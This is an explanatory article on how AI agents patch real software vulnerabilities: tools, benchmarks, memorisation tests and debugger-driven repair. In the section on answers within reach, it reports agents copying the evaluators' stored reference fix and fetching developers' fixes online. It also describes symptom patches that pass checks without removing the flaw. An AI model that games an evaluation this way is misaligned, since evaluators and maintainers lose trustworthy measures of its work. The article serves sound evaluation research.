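# How AI agents with debuggers, shells and test runners patch real software vulnerabilities, compared with human experts

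## What a patching agent is given and what it must do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to crash a server or run commands on somebody else's computer. When a vulnerability becomes public, it usually gets an entry in a worldwide catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and security engineers refer to it by its CVE number, such as CVE-2022-1276. A patch is a change to the program's code that is meant to remove the flaw. Writing one is slow because somebody has to find out why the program goes wrong, then fix it without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. Researchers and software companies now use AI agents to write patches and measure how well they do it.

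An agent is a large language model running in a loop. In each cycle, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next one. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and loop is the agent framework; well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. Some repair systems contain a language model but aren't agents in this sense, because their designers fixed the order of the steps in advance. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from systems in which the model directs the steps as it goes.

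Automatic repair is older than either kind. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between machines in Las Vegas. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven systems spent nearly twelve hours finding and patching flaws in custom-made software while probing their opponents for weaknesses. The winner, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference (DARPA, 2016). A successor contest with language models, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in 2025. Google's *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) reported that a pipeline of fixed steps around a Gemini model had repaired 15% of the bugs that error-detecting tools caught during unit tests. Meta later described these bugs as crashes from fuzzing, a different way of finding bugs, and the figure is often repeated with that description. Either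 way, it is long out of date. In September 2026 *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 known vulnerabilities from an older benchmark, and in 97.3% of them the input that used to trigger the flaw no longer did.

### The task

Many of the vulnerabilities in these evaluations are memory errors in C and C++, languages that let a program write past the end of a buffer, the memory set aside for a piece of data. Engineers find many of these errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and keeping the ones that make it fail. An input that triggers a vulnerability, and so shows that it exists, is called a proof-of-concept input, or PoC. It may be a malformed image file, for example.

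A memory error doesn't always cause a visible failure, since the stray bytes may land somewhere harmless. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses and stops the program at the first bad one. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for a widely used sanitizer, reports a typical twofold slowdown and warns against shipping the tool in finished products. When the sanitizer stops a program, it prints a report with the type of error and a crash trace, which lists the functions active at that moment with their files and line numbers.

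*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a typical task as the source code from before the fix and a written description of the bug. Sometimes the evaluators add a PoC and instructions for building and testing the program. Shen and colleagues give their agents more than is typical, in a container (a sealed-off working environment) that holds the project, the commands for compiling and running it, the PoC and the sanitizer report. The researchers switch off web search and limit most agents to $5 per task.

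Evaluators don't show the agent the reference patch, the human-written fix against which they judge the agent's work. Le and colleagues also withhold the maintainers' test, which the project's developers added with their fix. The project's regression tests, however, existed before the fix, and anyone changing the code can run them to check whether something that used to work has broken. Agents usually have to follow rules as well. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, requires a minimal patch and forbids agents to change or delete tests or to look through the project's version history.

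Patching is harder without a PoC. In *ExploreRepair* (2026), one of the agents has to write its own test to demonstrate the flaw. It traces how an attacker's input could reach the suspect code, runs the test, and revises it until the program visibly does the wrong thing. The agent then repairs the code and reruns the test.

### Tool calls

A language model produces text and can't run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how it acts through other software. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives its arguments. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another request or gives its final answer. The agent therefore learns about the program only through tool output, and it has to guess or request anything that output leaves out.

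The shell is the most general of these tools. It takes a command, such as one that compiles the project, and returns whatever the command printed. According to Anthropic's tool reference, a command in Claude Code gets two minutes by default, and normally ten at most, before the framework moves it to the background, and the model receives only part of very long output. Code search takes a word or pattern and returns the matching files, or the matching lines with their line numbers. A language server, a program that analyses code as a programmer's editor does, can handle more specific queries, such as where the code defines a function and which other functions call it. The editing tool in Claude Code replaces one exact piece of text with another. It returns an error if the old text is missing, or if the text occurs more than once and the agent hasn't asked to replace every copy.

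A debugger can pause a running program at a chosen line and show the values of variables, the raw contents of memory and the list of active functions. It can also set a watchpoint, which halts the program when a chosen piece of memory changes, and some recording tools let the user step backwards through a run. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes human experts working this way, tracing a bad value back from the crash to the point where it was corrupted.

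When a program comes without source code, a decompiler can turn its machine code into an approximation of the source. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) lists Ghidra and IDA Pro as the usual choices. The output is good for reading but much less suitable for editing. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), only 30% of the vulnerable functions decompiled by Ghidra would recompile, and 23% of those decompiled by Hex-Rays.

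The test runner executes the project's tests and lists those that failed, usually with each one's expected and actual results.

### One repair from start to finish

In an invented example, a photo-album program's file format allows titles of up to fifteen letters. C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so a fifteen-letter title exactly fills a sixteen-byte buffer.

```c
/* load.c: runs when the user opens an album */
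int title_fits(const char *title) {
    return strlen(title) <= 16;   /* mistake: should be < 16 */
}

/* view.c: runs later, to draw the page */
void show_title(const char *title) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, title);           /* 16 letters + zero byte = 17 bytes */
    draw(buf);
}
```

The agent begins by reproducing the failure. It builds the program with the sanitizer and opens the PoC, an album with a sixteen-letter title. The sanitizer reports a seventeen-byte write into a sixteen-byte buffer, with a crash trace that runs from `strcpy` up through `show_title` and `draw_page` to `main`. If the program had run normally, the agent would have to suspect its own build and fix that first, because a PoC that never triggered the failure can't later show that a patch works.

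The agent next looks for the root cause, the faulty logic that makes the failure possible. The crash trace points to `show_title`, where a hasty agent will start editing. A more careful agent traces how a sixteen-letter title got that far and searches the code for other places that handle titles. The search returns `title_fits` and `print_label`, a function in a third file that copies the same title into its own sixteen-byte buffer. `title_fits` is absent from the crash trace because it finished running long before the crash. The agent reads it, compares the number in the check with the limit in the file format, and concludes that the check allows one letter too many. If unsure, the agent can pause the program there in a debugger and watch the check accept a sixteen-letter title.

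The agent must now choose an edit. Changing `<=` to `<` in `title_fits` repairs the root cause. Making `show_title` copy only the first fifteen letters is a symptom patch, which stops the reported crash but leaves the faulty check in place.

The agent rebuilds the program. If compilation fails, it receives the error messages as text and corrects its edit. It then reruns the PoC, and the sanitizer reports no error with either patch. The root-cause fix makes the program reject the album because its title is too long, while the symptom patch lets the program open the album and show the title without its last letter. The existing regression tests also pass with both patches if they use only short titles. An agent that stops as soon as its checks pass therefore has no reason to prefer one patch to the other. But the symptom patch leaves the vulnerability in place, and the next user who prints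 a label for that album will trigger it. A maintainers' test that opens an album with a sixteen-letter title and checks that the program rejects it would distinguish the two patches.

Limiting the length of a copy is sometimes the proper fix. Meta illustrates repair with a function that copies text of any length into an eight-byte buffer, and a bounded copy is right there because the mistake is in the copying function. In another program, the same kind of edit can hide the problem without fixing it, and telling the two cases apart requires understanding the surrounding code.

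Real cases follow the same pattern, with more code between the mistake and the crash. Shen and colleagues describe CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has more than a certain number of arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. One check in the compiler used 14 instead of 13. As a result, the part of mruby that executes programs could receive loose arguments where it needed an array, and read memory it should not have. The crash trace showed only the part that executes programs. The human developers corrected the compiler, but an agent added a check where the crash occurred. The PoC stopped working, but a similar operation on arrays still caused the bad read. Worse, if the first argument happened to be an array, the program continued with the wrong arguments and reported no error.

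### Four jobs

Press accounts of AI that finds and fixes vulnerabilities tend to treat several jobs as one. Finding a flaw starts from code with no reported problem and, if it succeeds, produces a proof of concept (PoC). Patching a known flaw starts from that PoC or from a bug report. Checking the patch and getting it into the copies of the program that people use are further jobs.

Finding a flaw and patching it differ more than they may seem to, because a good bug report already contains part of what a finder has to work out. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws, withholds crash traces because a trace can name the vulnerable function and so remove the uncertainty that a security engineer faces in practice. Even writing a proof of concept (PoC) for a flaw that has already been described is a separate skill. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent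 frameworks on both PoC writing and patching, and the best scores at the time were 18% for PoCs and 34% for patches. The patching check was only that the program compiled and the sanitizer no longer reported the flaw.

Checking can be much more thorough than that. Le and colleagues rebuild the program and run each PoC ten times, in case the flaw appears only intermittently, before they run the regression tests and the maintainers' test. The agent runs some of the same checks as it works, but the evaluator has to judge the patch independently, with tests that the agent couldn't tailor it to.

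People review a patch before it is used, and they may reject it. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes automatic patches for open-source projects. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and break no existing tests, and then Google's engineers review it before the project's maintainers see it. Projects that restrict AI-written code receive no patches. In Google's 2024 pipeline, first-round reviewers rejected 10 to 20% of the patches that had passed every automatic test, because the patches either didn't fix the problem or made the code worse.

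Most evaluations of patching agents test only whether an agent can patch a known flaw. A high score therefore means that an agent given a report, and often a working PoC, usually produces a patch that passes the evaluator's checks. It does not measure whether the agent could have found the flaw or whether a maintainer would accept the patch. If the flaw is public, the human fix generally is too, and Shen and colleagues point out that the model may have been trained on it.

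## Choosing test vulnerabilities the model has not already seen fixed

A model trained on the human fix for a public flaw may reproduce it without working out what was wrong. Researchers call this memorisation, and it makes a test score hard to interpret, because an agent facing a newly reported flaw has no fix to remember. Evaluators therefore want flaws whose fixes the model has never seen. These take a lot of work to prepare, because for each one somebody has to produce a working PoC, a version of the project that compiles, and a reference patch that removes the flaw.

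### Where test cases come from

Old public flaws come with much of this material, so most benchmarks use them. SEC-bench draws on CVE records and OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Lee and colleagues had a group of agents set up each project, reproduce the flaw and prepare a reference patch, for $0.87 per task.

Meta built its AutoPatchBench benchmark from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in C and C++ projects. Only 136 met Meta's conditions. Each flaw had to crash the program every time and leave a usable crash trace, and the fixed program had to survive another round of fuzzing. In 113 of the 136, the root cause lies within a single function. These filters make the tests reliable but also favour flaws that are easy to reproduce and locate.

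Sanitizers make C and C++ flaws relatively easy to check. In Go, JavaScript and Python, flaws more often concern logins or web pages than memory, and somebody usually has to write a separate test for each one. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 CVEs in these three languages. Four security researchers removed every edit unrelated to the flaw from each fix. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them.

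Getting the flaws to run was harder. The team spent up to two hours on each CVE. Public PoCs existed for 442 of them, and the team got 192 of those PoCs to work. For the other 558 CVEs, the team tried to write a PoC from scratch and succeeded 38 times. This produced 230 tasks that an evaluator can execute and took at most 2,000 hours.

The Python benchmark *Vul4Py* uses tests that developers had already written. It draws on advisories in the Open Source Vulnerabilities database that mentioned a proof of concept, and keeps those that led to exactly one fix on GitHub, if that fix also added or changed tests. Researchers then checked by hand that the tests concerned the reported flaw. Of the 100 remaining flaws, 86 date from 2023 to 2025, but all the fixes are public.

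A benchmark can temporarily avoid fixes that models saw in training by using only very recent CVEs. LiveCVEBench does this, and *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns CVE records into runnable tasks. But a recent flaw is new only to models whose training ended before the fix came out, so evaluators have to keep replacing the tasks. After each replacement, new scores cannot be compared with old ones.

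*CVE-Factory* also reports that practice on old flaws can help with new ones. After Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, was trained on records of agents working through such tasks, its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. Training on a version of the set that contained only Python, JavaScript and Go still raised the number of C tasks it solved from 0 to 6. That looks like a general skill, which an evaluator would want to measure, whereas memorising a fix helps with only one flaw.

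The surest way to get a flaw the model has not seen is to write a new one. Security experts wrote 63 for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Shen and colleagues consider this too expensive to repeat across many projects. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless has 250 tasks, made by inserting new flaws into real projects that had once had a CVE. Its checks reject the published fix for the old CVE, so an agent gains nothing by remembering that fix. A smaller benchmark, ZeroDayBench, also inserts flaws into real projects.

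Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and kept 150 secret. Across eleven agents, scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, which suggests that the sets are about equally hard. The comparison can't show how much memory helps with old flaws, because the flaws in both sets were new. The agents also had to find the flaws themselves, so a failure on this benchmark may have nothing to do with patching.

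PatchBench, by Shen and colleagues, is a compromise between using old flaws and new ones. It takes real flaws from ARVO, moves them into newer versions of the same projects and rewrites the surrounding code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 300 (200 in the count by Wei and colleagues) | C, C++ | OSS-Fuzz and CVE records |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 | C, C++ | OSS-Fuzz flaws from ARVO |
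| PatchEval | 1,000, of which 230 run | Go, JavaScript, Python | CVEs from 2015 to 2025 |
| *Vul4Py* | 100 | Python | Public advisories, 2017 to 2025 |
| Test set of Le and colleagues | 112 | C, C++, Go, Rust | Public bug reports, advisories and fixes |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 14 languages | Recent public CVEs |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 63 | C, Java | New flaws by security experts |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | 6 languages | Flaws inserted into real projects |
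| CWE-bench | 250 | 8 languages | New flaws inserted into real projects |
| PatchBench | 213 | C, C++ | Old ARVO flaws moved into newer code |

### Measuring how closely a patch matches the known fix

AI companies don't publish their training data, so nobody outside can look up whether a particular fix was in it. Shen and colleagues instead measured how closely patches for SEC-bench tasks resembled the developers' own fixes. One of their examples comes from OpenEXR, a library for image files. The developers had added a check on a boundary, with an error message. Codex added the same check in the same place with the same return value, but it worded the message differently, wrote a comment and also changed the limit of a loop. A plain comparison of the text makes the two patches look quite different. The researchers therefore devised their own measure, DiffBLEU:

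```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc)      + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)
```

Δr stands for the developers' patch and Δc for the agent's, each as a list of added and removed lines. Cr and Cc are the relevant pieces of code around the two patches. Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares short runs of words and symbols. It is higher when more of the runs in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
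- BLEUw does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`.
- Match_ast compares structure. A compiler reads code as a tree in which, for example, a condition contains the statements that depend on it, and this term is the share of branches in the agent's version that also occur in the developers' version.
- Match_df compares the flow of data. It is the share of links between variables, where the value of one feeds into another, that the two versions have in common.

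Before the comparison, the software strips comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of error messages, with placeholders. It also keeps added and removed lines separate, so that deleting a check doesn't count as similar to adding one.

Shen and colleagues classed a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. The two terms for the patch text can contribute at most 0.6 and the two for the surrounding code at most 0.4, so a patch has to match in both respects to pass the threshold. To set the threshold, three security researchers judged whether patches by the model Kimi K2.6 for 100 ARVO flaws were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. On a second set of 100, the researchers judged every patch above 0.75 to be similar, and only 1.1% of those below it.

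The study compared models working alone with the same models inside agent frameworks. A model alone received the sanitizer report and the code the developers had changed, and could not run anything. An agent had the whole project, the PoC and the commands for building and testing.

| Model | Agent framework | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
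| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | | 11% | 25% |

### Is it memory?

The threshold measures similarity, and two patches can be similar without either being a copy. Many fixes are short, and some have one natural form. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes a Java library whose encryption let an attacker tamper with the data (CVE-2013-5960). The developers changed two lines. One selected a standard encryption mode that detects tampering, and the other set the required length of the authentication tag. All fourteen models in the study, from GPT-4o down to a small Mistral model, produced exactly those two lines. They may all have memorized the fix, but it is also the standard one, and a competent engineer who had never seen the project might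 well have written the same thing.

A control group of engineers who don't know the fix, or of models whose training ended before the fix came out, would help separate the two explanations. If a quarter of the control group's patches also scored above 0.75, the 25% for agents would not be evidence of memorization.

The rise from 11% to 25% is also ambiguous, because two effects may contribute to it. Both settings use the same model, with the same training data, and differ only in working conditions. Shen and colleagues suggest that the agent framework supplies better context, which brings out fixes that the model has memorised. But an agent that can read the rest of the project and test its edits should also write better patches, which will more often look like the developers' patch.

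The same ambiguity affects an argument in *Vul4Py*. Claude Sonnet 4 without tools repaired very few of the flaws, even when the prompt listed the lines that the developers had changed. Agents built on the same model did far better. *Vul4Py* concludes that their advantage comes from running and testing code, since the model could also have used a memorised fix without tools. If agent frameworks do bring out memorised fixes, as Shen and colleagues suspect, this argument does not rule out memorisation.

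Comparing old flaws with fresh variants of them is a more direct test. Garg and Degiovanni gave fourteen models 15 real Java flaws and 41 artificial variants that failed the same tests in the same way. At least one model repaired 8 of the 15 real flaws (53%), against 10 of the 41 variants (24%). Memorisation would produce such a gap, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Seventeen of the variants derive from just two flaws, and no model repaired any of the 17, so two difficult cases account for more than half of the failures. The variants may also be harder to repair than the real flaws. A program made them by slightly altering the repaired code, for example by changing the condition in the check that the developers had added. The altered code then contains a check that looks right but is wrong, whereas in the original flaw the check is missing. The models were already old in 2025,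 and each had a single attempt without tools.

Memorised text can't explain why agents do so well on SEC-bench. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC in 292 of the 300 tasks, and 66 of its patches scored above the DiffBLEU threshold. Without those 66 tasks, it still stopped the PoC in at least 226 of the remaining 234, or 97%. A model could still remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own way, which DiffBLEU would miss. Le and colleagues, whose own test cases are old public bugs, also argue against recall as the main explanation, because an agent that recalled the developers' fixes should pass the maintainers' tests too, and many patches that stop the PoC fail them.

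Memorisation probably raises scores on old flaws somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. This likely effect is still a good reason to build tests in which memorisation can't help.

### How PatchBench disguises old flaws

PatchBench attempts such a test and also addresses a second shortcut. The crash trace often points directly to the code that needs repair, so an agent can find the right function without understanding the flaw. Shen and colleagues wanted flaws whose crash traces wouldn't reveal where to make the fix.

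For each candidate from ARVO, they identified the functions that the developers' fix changed. If the fix changed a shared definition, they took the functions that used it while the PoC was running. They then listed the functions that were active when the program first reached the code that needed fixing and, separately, the functions in the crash trace. The overlap is the number of functions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

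Suppose that in the photo-album program from the previous section, `main` calls `open_album`, which calls the faulty `title_fits`. The crash trace contains `main`, `draw_page`, `show_title` and `strcpy`. These two call paths contain six different functions and share only `main`, so the overlap is 1/6. PatchBench accepts a flaw if none of the functions to be fixed is on the crash trace and the overlap is at most 1/2, so the album flaw would qualify.

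The researchers next moved the flaw into newer code. They reversed the developers' fix to get an edit that puts the flaw back, then searched the project's history for the newest version in which this edit still worked. The edit worked if the program compiled, the PoC triggered the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix stopped the error. To place the edit, their software looked for the matching lines together with the lines around them. If the surrounding lines had changed, it tried again with fewer of them, and it accepted only a unique match. If the edit did not work in any newer version, they dropped the flaw.

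A model could still paste in the old fix, so the researchers rewrote the code that needed fixing without changing what it did. One tool renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks of code, swapped the two sides of operations, and inserted distracting code. A second tool made less predictable changes, such as moving a condition into its own function. When a rewrite broke the program, the researchers repaired it by hand.

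They also wrote the reference patches by hand, starting from the developers' fixes, because public fixes are not always right. For a memory error in the graphics library Skia, ARVO lists a fix that deletes a setting, which changes how the fuzzer's input is read. The error remains, but the old PoC no longer triggers it, so an automatic check accepts the fix. The researchers discarded such tasks. More often the fix was sound but included unrelated edits, which they removed. They kept only projects that they could still fuzz and whose own tests they could run, since their checks on the agents' patches depend on both. This left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

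On these tasks, almost no patches resembled the reference. The share with a similarity score above 0.75 was 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Memory may explain part of the drop from SEC-bench, but some drop was inevitable because rewritten code offers new places and new forms for the same repair. The benchmarks also contain different flaws. In 208 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix is on the crash trace, where an agent is likely to look first and may well make the same edit. PatchBench excludes all such flaws, and about 40% of the agents' patches there scored zero because they changed a different part of the program. Isolating the effect of memory would require giving agents the same flaws in both the original and the rewritten code.

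The disguise prevents an agent from copying the text of a fix, but a model that remembers that mruby's compiler should have compared with 13, not 14, can still use that knowledge when the variables are renamed. PatchBench is also now public, so future models may train on it, though its researchers point out that others can apply the same method to newer flaws.

The selection makes PatchBench harder than everyday patching. On SEC-bench, only about three in ten flaws have a fix outside the crash trace. A PatchBench score therefore measures how well agents patch flaws whose cause they must trace, and probably understates how well they would patch a typical mix.

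### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent that can look up a fix doesn't need to remember it. Le and colleagues observed Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking up fixes in three ways.

In one case, an agent with its default tools, which include web search, was patching a flaw in a Go package for compressed files. After reading the bug report, it made four web requests, the last of which retrieved the developers' fix. It then wrote its own patch, which passed the PoC check and the maintainers' test, and linked to the page it had used. Switching off the search tools isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent with a shell can download the page with a command. Le and colleagues also cut the container off from the internet, except for its connection to the model.

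Another leak came from the evaluators' own files. In an early version of the test setup, the agent had full administrator rights and instructions to look in a folder for build and test information. That folder also held the developers' fix and the maintainers' test, which were stored there for the later evaluation. Given a flaw in PHP's debugger, the agent listed the folder, found the fix's location in a configuration file, and made identical edits. Errors of this kind affected about 5% of the cases in a full run, enough to change the order of closely ranked agents. Evaluators can prevent this by giving the agent an ordinary user account and a folder with only the files it needs, and by making the answers available only to their own program.

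The third route was the project's Git version history, which records every change and the reason given for it. If evaluators copy a whole project and only switch the files back to the vulnerable version, the agent can still read the later fix in the history with one command. Le and colleagues delete the history and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. *Vul4Py* bans reading the history, which works only as long as the agent complies.

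Not every such search is cheating. In the case that Le and colleagues describe, the flaw was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages, and according to the bug report, an earlier problem had returned. The agent searched the history for that problem, found how the developers had solved it, and applied the same change. The researchers acknowledge that a human developer would do the same. Past fixes show how a project prefers to solve a problem and what its code is supposed to do. A maintainer dealing with a new flaw can consult all of them, but the fix for the new flaw does not exist yet.

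Deleting the whole history removes information that agents would have in real use. Evaluators could delete only the changes made after the vulnerable version, which would match a maintainer's position more closely. In the bluemonday case, though, the agent would still have found its answer, because it copied a change made before that version. Whether that should count as a success depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar code or usefulness to a project.

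Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Six, including SEC-bench, supplied the full history with the fix still in it, and none blocked internet access at the network level. This matters for the DiffBLEU results too, because the agents in that study worked on SEC-bench and could run commands, while the models alone could not. If the history was still in their containers, the agents may have looked up some of the patches classed as memorised.

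## What debuggers, decompilers and code search add

An agent that can't look up the human fix has to work out a repair from the program itself. Code search helps it find the relevant code, a debugger shows the program's values as it runs, and a decompiler produces readable code when the source is unavailable. To measure what a tool contributes, researchers have to run an ablation, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without the tool. Few have done so, and most published comparisons are between whole systems that differ in several ways.

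### Code search

The simplest code search is a text search in the shell. *PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair agent that uses a language server instead. The model can request lines of code by file name and line range. It can also look up the file and line where a function or variable is defined, by giving its name and a place where the code uses it. A third request submits a patch for testing.

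These requests alone did not make a good agent. In wasm3, a program that runs WebAssembly code, the function `GetOpInfo` looked up an instruction in a table without checking that the instruction's number was within the table, so it could return a pointer to memory past the table's end. The sanitizer stopped the program only when another function used the pointer. By then `GetOpInfo` had finished, so the crash trace did not include it. A basic version of the agent read three lines around the crash and found the line where the pointer got its value, but never looked up `GetOpInfo`. It guessed at a check, put it in the wrong function, and produced similar patches when the researchers restarted it.

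Yu and colleagues gave an agent four aids and tested it with GPT-4o on 75 vulnerabilities, switching the aids off one at a time. With all four on, the agent repaired 77.3% of the vulnerabilities.

- Auto correction fixes faulty requests. If the model asks for very few lines, the software returns more, and it also corrects wrong line numbers in lookups and patches. Without this aid, the agent repaired 38.7%.
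- Chain compression makes obvious follow-up lookups without waiting for the model. When the model views the code around a crash, the software also finds where the suspect variable gets its value and which function supplied it. In the wasm3 case, this reduces four requests to one. Without it, the agent repaired 62.7%.
- Report purification removes memory addresses and other clutter from the sanitizer report, and adds explanations and repair suggestions. Without it, the agent repaired 64.0%.
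- Counterexample feedback shows the model its failed patches and tells it not to repeat them. Without it, the agent repaired 70.7%.

Auto correction had the largest of these effects, mostly because it fixed line numbers. Models of that generation often got them wrong, and a patch with wrong line numbers can't be applied. Claude Code's editing tool needs no line numbers, so a current agent would probably gain much less from auto correction. Chain compression is closer to what code search contributes, and switching it off reduced repairs from 58 to 47. But the ablation never removed the language server, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done without it.

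PatchAgent is better known for repairing 92.1% of 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, a figure that counts a flaw as repaired if any of five models repaired it. The best single model, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 84.8%, and GPT-4o repaired 78.1%. A patch passed if it stopped the PoC, introduced no memory leak and broke none of the project's functional tests. Such checks let some faulty patches through. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result, since GPT-4 Turbo repaired 8 of 10 further flaws that became public after its training data ended, compared with 70.8% of the main set.

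Searching with the two kinds of lookup took less than 2% of the repair time, while building and testing patches took about three quarters or more.

A patch can fail because the model lacks a small piece of code, as Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* illustrates. Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, encountered a flaw in the web server Nginx during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal. A correct patch depended on two type definitions, which tell the compiler what kind of data a name stands for, but they were in header files that the model had not been given. The team ran Aider, an open-source coding agent, 20 times without the definitions, and 5 of its patches compiled. When the team supplied both definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it concerns a single flaw, and a patch that compiles may still be wrong. An agent that compiles its own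 patches would get a compiler error about the unknown type and could then search for the definition.

The compiler can't catch every such gap. In one of Team Atlanta's practice flaws, a simplified version of Nginx stores each feature as one bit in 128 bits of memory. A faulty check confuses bytes with bits and accepts feature numbers up to 1,023. The correct limit is 64, the number of features that exist, but that number appears only as a constant in a header file. An agent that looked only at the size of the memory might well choose 128, which stops the overflow but still accepts features that don't exist. According to Team Atlanta, patches written without the constant consistently failed because they didn't compile or their logic was wrong.

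The team also trained a small model, based on Llama 3.2, to choose which definitions to fetch before GPT-4.1 wrote the patch, rewarding choices that led to sound patches. At three points in training, the two models together produced sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of 18 flaws. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the team gives no score for an untrained model in the same role, so the benefit of the training is unclear.

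### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

An agent that only reads source code has to guess which of the program's possible paths led to the crash. A debugger can show the path the program took and the values it held along the way.

A value seen in a debugger is useful only to someone who knows what it should have been. VulDebugger, the agent presented in *Agent That Debugs* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), therefore compares the program's actual state with the expected one. It starts with a condition that would have prevented the crash if it had been true at the line where the program crashed. For example, a divisor must not be zero, or a pointer must stay within the memory set aside for it. The researchers derive this condition, which they call the crash-free constraint, from the type of error the sanitizer detected. They state it in plain English because GPT-4 had trouble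 with formal notation. In one case, GPT-4 misread a double negative and concluded that the faulty code was already correct.

The model then chooses lines at which to pause the program. At each one, a prompt tells it to work out what should be true there, given the constraint, and to compare that with the actual values. The repair of CVE-2016-3623, a division by zero in the image library libtiff, went as follows:

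1. The program crashed in the function `cvtRaster`, where it divided by a variable called `horizSubSampling`. The constraint was that this variable must not be zero.
2. The model read `cvtRaster` and found that nothing in it changed the variable.
3. It moved to the calling function, `tiffcvt`. The debugger showed that the variable was already zero there, and again the function contained no line that set it.
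4. It moved to `main`, which set the variable from the user's input. The debugger showed zero there too, and the model placed its fix in `main`, just before the call to `tiffcvt`.

An agent without this information might have added a check next to the division. That would have stopped the crash but let the bad value pass through two functions first.

Liu and colleagues tested VulDebugger with GPT-4o on 50 real flaws in C projects, with up to three tries each. It stopped the PoC in 30 of them (60%). The researchers judged 19 of these patches equivalent to the developers' fixes, while the other 11 used different logic. AutoCodeRover, an agent that relies on code search, stopped the PoC in 14 cases with the same model. GPT-4o alone, given the faulty function and the crash information, stopped it in 8, and an older trained model called VulRepair stopped it in 2. VulDebugger and AutoCodeRover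 also differ in their prompts and in how they retry, so the debugger may not explain all of VulDebugger's large lead.

In their ablation, the researchers removed the crash-free constraint but kept the debugger, and repairs fell from 30 to 22. Knowing what to look for therefore seems to matter a good deal, but the study can't show how many repairs the debugger itself contributed.

Most repairs took two rounds of debugging after a required first look at the crash. One took 12, and the rest took at most 7. A debugger can also mislead the model. In CVE-2016-10094, another libtiff flaw, the model paused the program at a line that ran several times. The debugger stopped the first time the line ran, but the crash happened on a later pass. The model assumed the values it saw were those at the crash and wrongly concluded that a variable had never been set. The developers' fix changed `>=` to `>`.

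### A full debugging session

In VulDebugger, the model can run the program to a chosen line and print values. DebugHarness, which Sun and colleagues presented in April 2026, gives the model more debugging tools. Besides the standard debugger GDB, it has pwndbg, an extension that shows how a program has divided up its memory, and rr, which records a run and can replay it backwards. GDB on its own mostly moves forwards, so an agent that steps too far may have to start again.

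A session begins with the sanitizer report. The software identifies the type of error and adds advice on how to investigate it. For an overflow on the stack, the part of memory that holds a function's local variables, the advice is to find the bad write and run the program backwards from there to see how the index or length grew too large. The instructions also require the model to state and test a hypothesis before editing anything. The model then alternates between reading code through a language server and sending commands to the debugger. It can summarise very long output or write a short script to extract the relevant part. Once it has settled on a cause, it writes a patch, and the software rebuilds the program and runs the PoC and the tests. Any failure goes back to the model in condensed form.

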